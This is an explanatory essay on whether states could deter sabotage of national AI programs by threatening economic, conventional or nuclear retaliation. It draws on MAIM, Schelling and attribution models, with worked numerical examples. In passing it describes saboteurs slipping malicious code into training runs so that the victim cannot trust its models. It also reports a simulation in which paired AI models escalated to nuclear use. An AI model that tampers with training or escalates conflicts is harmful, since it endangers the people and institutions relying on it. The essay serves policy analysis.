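# Could a state deter sabotage of its AI program by threatening to retaliate in another domain?

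## What would be attacked, and why would the answer have to come from another domain?

A national AI program consists of the data centers, specialized chips, trained models, staff and power supply that a state relies on for its most advanced AI. In the United States, private companies own most of it. Sabotage here means deliberately disabling or degrading a rival's program by covert, cyber or armed means. Since 2025, a small group of strategists has argued over whether great powers would sabotage each other's programs as AI grows more capable, and what might stop them. One possibility is cross-domain deterrence, which means making threats in one field, such as nuclear weapons or trade, to prevent an attack in another.

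No state is publicly known to have lost its leading AI program to a rival, so most writers on the subject reason from theory or from analogy with other weapons. Governments have offered little guidance. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the tasks facing AI security, and a US strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states ranked as the most important. The panel was small, but as of July 2026 the US government had indeed not announced how it would respond to an attack on privately owned AI assets, so a rival could reasonably judge the risk of attacking them acceptable.

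### What a saboteur could destroy

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as valuable assets. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Everything on the list except the chips consists of files, so a company that keeps copies in another building still has them after a fire. An interrupted training run can resume from the last saved version.

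Copies help much less against tampering. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a saboteur might slip malicious code into a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the victim unable to trust its own models with sensitive work. Backups made after the tampering would be corrupted too, so the victim would have to go back to the last clean version, if anyone could tell which one that was.

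Hardware is harder to replace, and weights are useless without chips to run them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large operator typically needs about 24 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 months in Germany. OpenAI completed the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. These figures are for new construction and exclude the earliest planning and permitting. Rebuilding might be faster, because the site and perhaps the grid connection already exist, or slower, if chip makers have sold their output to other buyers. A year or two seems a fair guess for one large site. If a saboteur disabled many sites at once, their owners would all compete for the same scarce equipment.

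The financial loss from an attack would be large but bearable for a rich state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center, which is no longer big enough to train the most advanced models, is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime, and that each year of delay costs about $550 million. Chips and servers account for most of the capital cost, and operators replace them every three to six years anyway. But the state could not buy back the lost time. More computing power yields better models, which help to build the next generation, so a state that stops for a year while its rival keeps working may fall more than a year behind. It would also permanently lose any experienced researchers killed in the attack.

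Analysts disagree about how much of a country's AI capacity a single attack could remove. The United States hosted around three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Brookings instead stresses the danger of concentrating value in single facilities. Both could be right, because a country's chips may be spread widely while its most important training run sits in one or two places.

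### From tampering to missiles

Delaney ranks the forms of sabotage from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, physical sabotage that no government admits to, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear weapons. Delaney expects likelihood to fall steeply as severity rises. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also mentions supply-chain interference and information campaigns that feed local resentment of data centers, both milder than anything on Delaney's list.

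On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings. This is good evidence that a state will target data centers. But because these were commercial cloud sites abroad, hit during a war that had already begun, the strikes are weak evidence that a state would try to cripple a nuclear power's AI program in peacetime.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

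Strategists usually assume that a state would sabotage a rival's AI program out of fear of what the rival is about to build. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that a state might feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival was close to building AI that could neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

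In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might devise weapons that nobody else could defend against, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They argue that other powers would see a threat to their survival in either case, so they would disable the project rather than wait.

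Delaney restates this as three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur (the roles could be swapped). First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. Second, China therefore carries out sabotage serious enough to delay the American program by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first premise about 70%, the second about 60% if the first holds, and the third about 60% if both do, or roughly 25% for all three. These are one analyst's guesses. Retaliation bears on the third premise, because a saboteur that expects its victim to hit back rather than back down may never start.

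The theory includes an escalation ladder, with covert operations that spoil training runs near the bottom and physical damage to AI infrastructure near the top. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the early steps as a way to show the rival how alarmed the saboteur is and how much further it would go, while leaving time to negotiate. The clearest trigger it describes is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja also favor mutual inspection, talks about such thresholds, and restraint in fortifying data centers where this would look like a drastic escalation.

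All this assumes that AI projects stay easy to see and easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because the data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that today's projects are probably visible and vulnerable, but doubt this will last. In their version, laboratories would need security tight enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet loose enough for rival states to look in and interfere.

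### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD is the best-known case of deterrence by punishment, which prevents an attack by threatening retaliation. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists two components of credible deterrence, a credible threat against an adversary that attacks and credible restraint toward one that does not. Without the restraint, the adversary has nothing to gain by holding back.

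Nuclear punishment depends on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survived the enemy's first attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, contrasts this with a counterforce attack, in which a superpower uses nuclear weapons to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces. An interview published by Luisa Rodriguez lists three ways to escape a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the networks leaders would use to order a launch, or build missile defenses good enough to stop the remaining missiles. Nuclear powers have therefore spent heavily to hide, harden and scatter their forces.

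Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven conditions for mutual assured destruction (MAD): the attack is unmistakable, the victim sees it coming, the victim knows who sent it, the means of retaliation survive, the retaliation gets through, the weapons stay under control, and both sides understand all of this beforehand.

MAIM resembles MAD in that each side can attack what the other values most. But MAIM threatens to act before the rival finishes its project, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it needs no second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it does not need attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) either, because the prospect of losing the project deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. Mazarr objects that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance, which rested on neither side being able to strike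 first and get away with it.

A victim that wants to restore something like the Cold War balance can deter attacks by denial, which means making them unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends denial through a more resilient AI industry, and Mazarr would conceal, disperse and fortify the facilities. But Perry World House cites a 2024 RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers, and Brookings warns that physical fortification is costly and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones. As long as denial is incomplete, the victim has to rely partly on punishment.

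### Lost means and doubtful will

Sabotage of an AI program targets data centers and models, so the victim still has its submarines, bombers, cyber units and banks to retaliate with. A nuclear first strike, by contrast, targets the forces that would retaliate, and if it works, the victim has little left to respond with.

A little algebra makes the difference plain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the point at which a nuclear attacker would be indifferent between striking and waiting:

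$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $V$ is the prize for succeeding, $D$ is the damage of nuclear war, and $I$ is a fixed penalty for making the attempt. $V^*$ is the smallest prize that would make the strike worthwhile. If $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy needs a prize of about 12, while one with a 10% chance needs a prize of 910. The attacker suffers $D$ only when the strike fails, so the decision depends heavily on how likely the victim's forces are to survive.

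In sabotage, the chance of success is separate from the chance of punishment. Let $p$ be the chance that the sabotage works, $r$ the saboteur's estimate of the chance that the victim retaliates whether it works or not, and $D$ now the damage done by that retaliation. The threshold becomes $V^* = (I + rD)/p$. With $p$ at 90% and the same costs as before, a saboteur that puts $r$ at 90% needs a prize of about 101, while one that puts it at 5% needs less than 7. Better sabotage does not reduce $r$, which depends on what the saboteur believes about the victim's will.

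The victim may also be unwilling to retaliate. Its cities are still standing and its people are mostly unhurt. Retaliation would not bring the program back, and it would expose everything the victim still has to another round of attacks. The theory of credibility deals with how a threat can be believable under these conditions.

Sabotage could also weaken the victim's means of retaliating. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a state whose armed forces run on the disabled data centers would lose some of its ability to fight. Nuclear command systems are less exposed, since a state can cut them off from outside networks. But even forces that the sabotage leaves intact may be worth less a few years later. If the saboteur's own program continues and pulls far ahead, the saboteur might eventually find a way to disarm the victim, which is the danger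 Pimpale describes.

The obvious response would be to attack the saboteur's own AI program. The victim would still need missiles or cyber units to do this, because its disabled AI program could not carry out the attack. The threat of such an attack may also be too weak to deter sabotage. Delaney observes that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader, and a state with a small AI program has little to lose if the two sides attack each other's data centers. The United States has most of the world's AI computing, so it would lose more than almost any opponent.

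So a serious threat has to target something else the saboteur values. Mazarr wants the victim to keep an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", which fall into four kinds: nuclear, conventional (armed force without nuclear weapons), cyber and economic. Proposals for using them differ widely. Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples of responses the United States might commit to. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review and suggest that China could be risking nuclear war if it disabled an American AI project with a cyberattack.

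## What makes a threat to answer in a different domain believable?

States threatened to answer one kind of attack with another long before the practice had a name. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, give the example of Sparta, which tried to deter Athens with its army while Athens relied on its navy. Neither threat prevented the war. The term "cross-domain deterrence" seems to have originated in US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, early in the Obama administration. Officials there worried about how much the country depended on satellites and computer networks. China had tested an anti-satellite missile in 2007, and cyberattacks from Russia had hit Estonia that year and Georgia the next. The United States relied on satellites so heavily that trading attacks on satellites looked like a bad exchange, much as trading attacks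 on data centers does now.

In 2010 the Pentagon gave classified briefings to a group of academics and industry experts, who puzzled over how to threaten military retaliation for cyberattacks that might turn out to be mere nuisances. In 2011 the White House said it might respond to cyberattacks by diplomatic, informational, military or economic means, but it didn't say which attacks would bring which response.

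The Defense Department also paid for some of the scholarship that followed. The political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke edited the 2019 volume *Cross-Domain Deterrence* and later combined a decade of research into a general theory in *Elements of Deterrence*. Mallory's 2018 paper for the RAND Corporation, *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, set a demanding standard for success: an opponent should have no incentive to start or escalate a conflict at any level in any domain. Gartzke and Lindsay expect less. They think deterrence steers rivals, so a state that blocks one course of action should expect its rival to look for another. On this view, rivals may turn to sabotaging AI programs partly because nuclear weapons have made open war too dangerous.

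### Tools for winning and tools for warning

Gartzke and Lindsay mainly find that different means serve different ends, and that a state usually has to sacrifice some of one end to get more of another. They distinguish "winning", which means prevailing in a fight, from "warning", which means convincing a rival that a fight would be a mistake. *The U.S. Department of Deterrence* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2024) adds "watching" a rival in secret and "working" with others.

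Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare land, sea, air, nuclear, space and cyber forces on three measures: how believable they make a threat, how well they fight, and how much cost and risk they save. Ground troops make threats believable because they are slow, expensive and hard to hide, so a rival can see that they are present and will probably stay. Ships and aircraft fight well but can leave, which makes a promise to use them easier to break. Cyber forces are cheap but bad for making threats, because a threat specific enough to believe gives the target enough information to find the weakness and patch it. Nuclear weapons are good for making threats because a state can show them to its enemies without making them less destructive, since nobody has a reliable defense against a large attack. Lindsay and Gartzke admit that the comparison is extremely coarse,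 and it treats each domain as if a state used it alone.

Sabotage belongs to a strategy called deception, which seeks an advantage without a fight or a convincing threat. A saboteur chooses it because it takes few resources and is easy to deny. To deter the saboteur, the victim has to give a warning, but some of its best weapons are useless for that because they have to stay secret. General John Hyten, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, said, "You can't deter people if everything you have is in the black." For example, if the victim has hidden access to the networks of the saboteur's laboratories, it would lose that access by announcing it and deter nobody by keeping quiet.

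During the Cold War, the United States made its threats more believable by stationing troops in Europe as a tripwire. The troops might not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. AI programs have no obvious equivalent. A missile strike on a data center or the murder of researchers might provoke the same anger, but corrupting a training run kills no one and may cause no visible damage. Threats of severe retaliation are therefore least believable against the mildest forms of sabotage.

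The troops in Europe also show how a state can combine tools, with soldiers supplying the commitment and nuclear weapons the punishment. The Biden administration hoped for something similar on a much larger scale from "integrated deterrence", its plan to coordinate every military domain with diplomacy, economic policy and allies. Kroenig, a political scientist who reviewed *Elements of Deterrence*, takes it to show that the search for one best integrated strategy will fail, and that governments must first decide what they want most. A visible show of force, for instance, helps coercion but spoils deception. This seems right as a warning against slogans, but a victim could still pair a response that it would probably carry out with one that would do serious damage.

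Lindsay and Gartzke also think that nuclear weapons limit how severe cyber aggression gets, because no state wants to find out whether a catastrophic attack on infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation. States harm each other all the time with less severe attacks, and Lindsay and Gartzke add that massive retaliation has little relevance to modest disputes. Whether a threat to retaliate for sabotage of an AI program is believable therefore depends heavily on whether the saboteur thinks of the program as vital infrastructure, like a power grid, or as a set of company computers.

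### Judging a response by its means or by its consequences

A response is proportionate if it roughly matches the injury, and rivals can judge this more easily when both use familiar weapons. The Pentagon's 2010 group worried that newer weapons had no visible history of use and that states shared no norms about them. Even a move meant to de-escalate might look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

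*Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes* (Vince, 2015) records a discussion at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants imagined a separate escalation ladder for each domain, side by side like the bars of a graphic equalizer, each with thresholds for harassment, armed conflict and major war. It is hard to say which rung on the cyber ladder matches which rung on the conventional one. The notes also suggest a formula for the risk of escalation, in which the risk falls as the adversary becomes more afraid of what the other side holds in reserve, but nobody had measured any of the formula's terms.

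Some participants asked whether analysts should give more weight to the consequences of an attack than to the means. The two can lead to opposite judgments. The United States had a military objective when it bombed Iraq's electric grid in 1991, but critics called the attack disproportionate because of what the loss of power did to civilians.

A saboteur and its victim may disagree about whether to judge sabotage of an AI program by its means or its consequences. Malicious code in a training run is a computer intrusion, which states constantly tolerate, but it might set the victim back a year in a technology on which its security depends. A victim focused on that loss might regard a missile strike on one of the saboteur's data centers as a moderate response. A saboteur focused on the means would see the strike as the start of a war, and each government could sincerely believe that the other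 had escalated. This disagreement also makes the threat less believable beforehand, because a saboteur that considers its own attack minor will suspect that the threat of a missile strike is a bluff.

Mallory argues that the public will accept a deterrence policy as legitimate only if it sees the threatened response as proportionate. Mallory also ranks deterrent strategies, preferring those that do not escalate a conflict, that a government can reverse, and that deny the attacker its gains rather than punish it. Economic sanctions rank fairly well if the other side does not treat them as an escalation. Irreversible, escalatory punishment, such as a missile strike, ranks last. This order suits a government that wants to keep a crisis under control, but a saboteur weighing losses against gains may fear the lowest-ranked options most.

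The target of a signal can also misread it. *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a chapter by Arie from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, relays an argument by the scholars Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo about a hypothetical American cyberattack on Russia's nuclear command networks. Even if Washington intended the attack as a warning, Moscow might mistake it for the start of an attempt to disable its weapons and respond by giving more officers the authority to launch. A victim that struck the saboteur's data centers would run a similar risk if the saboteur's military also used them.

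Having more domains to respond in gives a state more choices between doing nothing and going to war, but it also gives a conflict more ways to grow. Mallory sketches a hypothetical nine-step path that starts with online trolling, moves through proxy forces and a terrorist attack to the blinding of satellites, and ends with nuclear weapons, changing domain at most of the steps. A victim choosing a response in a new domain would have to consider where the saboteur might go next.

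### When the saboteur holds back and when the victim retaliates

Barnett and Scher note that deterrence requires clear red lines, the ability to carry out a threat, and the will to do it. They have in mind a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, but a state that threatens to retaliate for sabotage needs the same things. The earlier threshold for sabotage left out attribution. With attribution added and the fixed penalty dropped, a saboteur that weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

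$$a \times r \times C > s \times B$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the saboteur, $r$ is the chance that it then retaliates, and $C$ is the harm the retaliation does to the saboteur. The chance that the sabotage works is $s$, and $B$ is what the saboteur gains if it does. $B$ includes any losses the saboteur avoids, such as the danger of facing a rival with overwhelming AI. All five values are the saboteur's own estimates.

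As before, the condition assumes that the victim retaliates whether or not the sabotage succeeds. It also assumes that the saboteur keeps its gains despite being punished, and that a state that refrains from sabotage will not face retaliation. If the victim might still blame that state for an accident or for someone else's attack, the state has less to gain by refraining, so the threat deters less.

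The victim faces a different calculation, since retaliation cannot restore its program. It gains by retaliating only if

$$R > q \times L$$

where $R$ is what retaliation is worth to it in reputation and future safety, $q$ is the chance that the saboteur escalates in return, and $L$ is what that would cost the victim. Lindsay and Gartzke observe that the Pentagon's official definition of deterrence does not explicitly mention the cost to the defender of carrying out its threat. Yet this cost is the main reason to doubt the threat. A saboteur estimates $r$ largely by asking whether its victim would find retaliation worthwhile, and the responses that hurt the saboteur most tend to provoke the most dangerous replies. So as $C$ rises, $r$ usually falls.

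Concern for its reputation can give a state a strong reason to carry out a threat. Mallory writes that a state that bluffs and then backs down leads others to expect more bluffs, and that correcting this impression is difficult, sometimes prohibitively so in the middle of a conflict. A victim that plans to rebuild its data centers also has a practical reason to retaliate, which is to deter another attack on them.

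States do not always calculate this way. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had done the calculations first. People expect armies to defend their homelands even when the defense is hopeless, but many other places are not worth a war. A missile that hits a data center in Texas is plainly an attack on the American homeland. Code that spoils a training run in the same building is less clearly one, and an attack on an American company's data center abroad is less clear still.

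When nobody takes retaliation for granted, a government can try to change its own incentives in advance. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, make the other side unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A law that automatically imposed sanctions after a confirmed attack would be an attempt at binding. A president who publicly promised a military response would be staking their reputation. But a government that has committed itself and misjudged its rival must still carry out a threat that has already failed.

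A believable threat does not guarantee peace, because the saboteur can make credible threats of its own about what will happen if the victim retaliates. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play out simulated nuclear crises against each other. Two copies of Claude, the pairing with the highest mutual credibility, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also had high credibility, reached nuclear use on the sixth turn of a game that lasted 40. This is weak evidence about human leaders, but it illustrates how two sides can believe each other's threats and both still escalate.

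### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the saboteur thinks its attack has a 60% chance of working ($s = 0.6$) and would be worth 100 units if it worked ($B = 100$), so its expected gain is 60. Suppose it also sees a 70% chance that the victim will identify it ($a = 0.7$).

| Retaliation | Cost to the saboteur ($C$) | Chance of retaliation ($r$) | Expected punishment | Enough to outweigh 60? | Smallest $r$ that would deter |
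|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 20 | 0.9 | 12.6 | No | None: even certainty gives only 14 |
| Conventional | 150 | 0.5 | 52.5 | Not quite | About 57% |
| Nuclear | 10,000 | Unknown | 70 for each percentage point of $r$ | Yes, if $r$ is above 0.9% | About 0.9% |

The economic threat fails because it would do too little harm. The saboteur already fully expects the victim to carry it out, so greater resolve would not help. The conventional threat falls just short of deterring the saboteur, so modest changes could make it work. If the chance of attribution rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the expected punishment rises to 63.75 and the saboteur holds back. Better protection would also work, because at $s = 0.5$ the expected gain drops to 50, below the current expected punishment of 52.5. Threatening sanctions and conventional force together raises the expected punishment to 65.1, which is also enough,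 provided that imposing sanctions does not make the victim less willing to use force.

Suppose, in the same units, that retaliation of any kind is worth 50 to the victim in reputation and future safety. Sanctions might carry a 10% risk of a reply that does 20 in damage, an expected loss of 2, so the victim would almost certainly impose them. Conventional strikes might carry a 30% risk of a reply that does 150 in damage, an expected loss of 45. They would be barely worthwhile, which is why the saboteur puts $r$ at only one half. If nuclear retaliation had a 90% chance of bringing a nuclear reply that did 10,000 in damage, the expected loss would be 9,000, and no sensible leader would accept that for a benefit of 50.

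The nuclear threat needs only about a 0.9% chance of retaliation to deter sabotage, but a saboteur that expects its victim to decide calmly might put that chance at zero.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explains how a nuclear threat might have a small chance of being carried out without depending on a leader's willingness to start a nuclear war. Announcing a 1% chance of a nuclear response would not work, because a leader who says "I may retaliate" admits to having kept the choice, and the rival can guess how the leader will choose once the damage is done. The threat works only if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control.

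Schelling imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the boat may tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, the similar risk comes from forces on high alert, false alarms, officers acting on delegated authority, and hurried decisions by people who disagree about what the enemy intends. A small war also carries this risk, so Schelling argues that threatening one confronts an opponent with both the direct damage and a higher risk of a general war that neither side wants.

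The expected punishment from the conventional threat in the example was 7.5 too low to deter the saboteur, but a small risk of nuclear escalation could make up the difference. The overall chance that the victim identifies the saboteur and strikes back with conventional weapons is 35%. If those strikes had a 0.22% chance of growing into a nuclear war in which the saboteur lost 10,000, the expected punishment would rise by 7.7, and the saboteur would hold back without the victim having to threaten nuclear war.

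But the victim faces the same 0.22% risk, which adds 22 to its own expected loss. That raises the loss from 45 to 67, more than the 50 that retaliation was worth. A victim that thought this through would no longer retaliate, and a saboteur that knew this would lower $r$. The extra risk helps deter sabotage only if the victim underrates it, values its reputation more highly, or has committed itself to retaliating beforehand.

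Schelling worked out when such a threat is worth making in the first place. Let $P$ be the chance that the threat fails for some reason unrelated to its size, such as a misjudged rival or a message that does not get through. Let $Y$ be the threatener's loss if it ends up carrying out the threat, measured in multiples of what it gains if the threat succeeds, and let $\pi$ be the chance that it carries out the threat after an attack. Making the threat pays, on average, only if

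$$(1-P) - P\pi Y > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi < \frac{1-P}{PY}$$

So the risk of nuclear war that the victim creates must be large enough to deter the saboteur but small enough to be worth taking. In the example, the minimum is 0.6%, which is the 0.9% chance of retaliation multiplied by the 70% chance of attribution. Suppose that nuclear war would harm the victim 100 times as much as preventing the sabotage would benefit it. If the threat has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the maximum risk worth taking is 9%, well above the minimum. If it has a two-in-three chance of failing, perhaps because the saboteur is desperate, the maximum drops to 0.5%, and no level of risk would both deter the saboteur and be worth taking.

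Too many safety precautions can also weaken the threat because, as Schelling remarks, reducing the risk to oneself reduces it for the opponent too. A nuclear power with excellent command procedures and a habit of keeping crises quiet is less likely to stumble into war, and its rivals may know that. Few people would want it to be less careful just to make its threats in defense of data centers more believable.

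Leaders may also not weigh tiny probabilities in proportion to their size, as the calculation requires. In the example, a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation produces an expected punishment of 70 and deters, while a 0.5% chance produces 35 and does not. No intelligence service could tell those two probabilities apart. One leader might round both down to zero, while another might think of burned cities and find both intolerable. Experience may also make leaders complacent. Schelling compares a crisis that passes without war to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no evidence that the game is safe. A government that had sabotaged a rival three times without being punished might still feel encouraged to try a fourth.

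Ellsberg warned that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and all the numbers here are made up. The 10,000 stands for a large nuclear war. If a single weapon were used against a remote target, the saboteur's loss might be 1,000, and the chance of retaliation would then have to reach nearly 9%. A saboteur that fears for its survival would put $B$ far above 100, so every kind of retaliation would have to be more likely in order to deter it.

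Whatever numbers are used, a punishment that hurts the saboteur less than it expects to gain is not enough on its own, even if it is certain. The expected punishment from every threat in the table is also proportional to the chance of attribution, $a$. If good concealment cuts $a$ from 0.7 to 0.1, the expected punishment from conventional retaliation falls from 52.5 to 7.5, and the nuclear threat needs a 6% chance of being carried out instead of 0.9%.

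## What must the victim be able to prove, and what does the law allow?

Before a victim can name a saboteur, it has to establish that it was attacked. Training runs fail and hardware burns out without sabotage. In 2021 a fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg, in which no foreign power was involved, knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). An attack can also look like an accident. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) notes that while the Stuxnet worm was ruining centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers and domestic saboteurs. An AI company whose new model came out worse than expected would probably suspect its own engineers first too.

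Next, the victim has to work out who did it. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders got into American military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and a strike team went to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. AI could make identifying attackers easier, because it can analyze large amounts of evidence, or harder, because attackers may all use similar tools or have an AI imitate someone else's style. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open which effect will be larger.

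A saboteur may want the victim to know who was responsible if it means the attack as a warning, but it has good reason to hide its identity if it only wants to delay its rival.

Finally, the victim has to persuade others, such as allies whose help it wants with sanctions, and it may have excellent evidence that it cannot show them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that publishing evidence may expose the source or method behind it. Much of the evidence of AI sabotage would also be in a private company's logs, which the company might not want its investors to read.

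### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem, with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which can indicate an attack when there was none, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

An attacker gains $x$ from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains $y$ from retaliating against the guilty party, but gets only $y-1$, a loss, if it hits an innocent one. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability $\beta$, its expected gain from retaliating is

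$$\beta y + (1-\beta)(y-1) = y-(1-\beta)$$

so it retaliates only if $\beta$ is greater than $1-y$. An attacker strikes if $x$ is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its own chance of suffering retaliation.

The earlier inequality for deterrence used a fixed chance of attribution for one saboteur. In this model, that chance depends on how other states behave. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become bolder too. For example, if Washington assumed that China was behind every failed training run, Russia could sabotage American laboratories fairly safely.

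In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. The countries are only labels. There are three equally likely cases: Israel gets the opportunity to attack, Saudi Arabia does, or neither does. The table gives the chance that an attack produces each signal, before and after Iran improves its detection of Israeli attacks.

| | Iran notices nothing | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
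|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose $y$ is 1/4, so Iran has to be more than 75% sure before it retaliates. At first Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Signal 1 then makes Iran 76% sure that Israel is guilty, which is just enough for it to retaliate. Signal 2 can only come from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates after that too.

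After the improvement, Iran never misses an Israeli attack, but a third of these attacks now look like Saudi ones. Iran is therefore only 38% sure of Saudi guilt after Signal 2, and it stops retaliating after that signal. Saudi Arabia, no longer deterred, attacks at every opportunity. Signal 1 is now more likely to come from a Saudi attack, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt drops to 62% and it stops retaliating after that signal too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran detects more of the attacks on it.

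The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Iran's original suspicion of Israel was barely above the threshold, so a small change was enough to change the outcome. In the same model, better detection always helps if the defender can correctly identify who is behind the newly detected attacks. An AI laboratory that installs sensors to catch tampering would do well to pay for forensic work too, or its government may have suspicious incidents that it can't act on.

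More certainty can also backfire. Suppose American investigators learn to recognize a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They are sure when they find the snippet, but when they don't, they begin to doubt that North Korea was responsible. In the paper's example, the attacker exploits this doubt by raising its rate of attack from 25% to 33%.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, but giving it a milder one sometimes does, because a defender that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon. A victim that could impose sanctions might therefore impose them when it would otherwise have sent missiles, and a saboteur could expect this. A defender that can commit itself in advance does best to threaten more retaliation after some signals than it otherwise would, but sometimes less when attribution is especially ambiguous.

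The result about weapons deserves limited weight, because Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit is willing to retaliate, and a saboteur may doubt that. Their game also ends once the defender has retaliated, so the defender doesn't have to fear a nuclear reply.

### Why a victim may say nothing

A government that knows who attacked it may still keep quiet to protect its sources. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a state may also let an act go unpunished to stay free to do the same thing itself. This would apply to any great power that plans to sabotage foreign data centers.

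Fear of escalation is a third reason. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reviews a book on this by the political scientist Austin Carson. During the Korean War, the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part and that Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Both the Soviet Union and the United States, whose airmen were fighting these pilots, kept this secret. Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. An announcement would have stirred up hawks at home, and each side might have misread the other's intentions. Israel and Syria similarly avoided saying what Israeli aircraft had bombed in Syria in 2007.

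A victim could easily hide the corruption of a training run, because outsiders would see nothing. A burnt-out data center is harder to hide, now that anyone can buy satellite images and amateur investigators expose secret operations. But Winter-Levy stresses the difference between knowing something and acknowledging it, and governments often refuse to confirm what everyone already believes. A victim that stays silent can retaliate in secret without humiliating the saboteur, but a secret punishment doesn't warn anyone else. A saboteur that expects the victim to stay silent may also expect to go unpunished.

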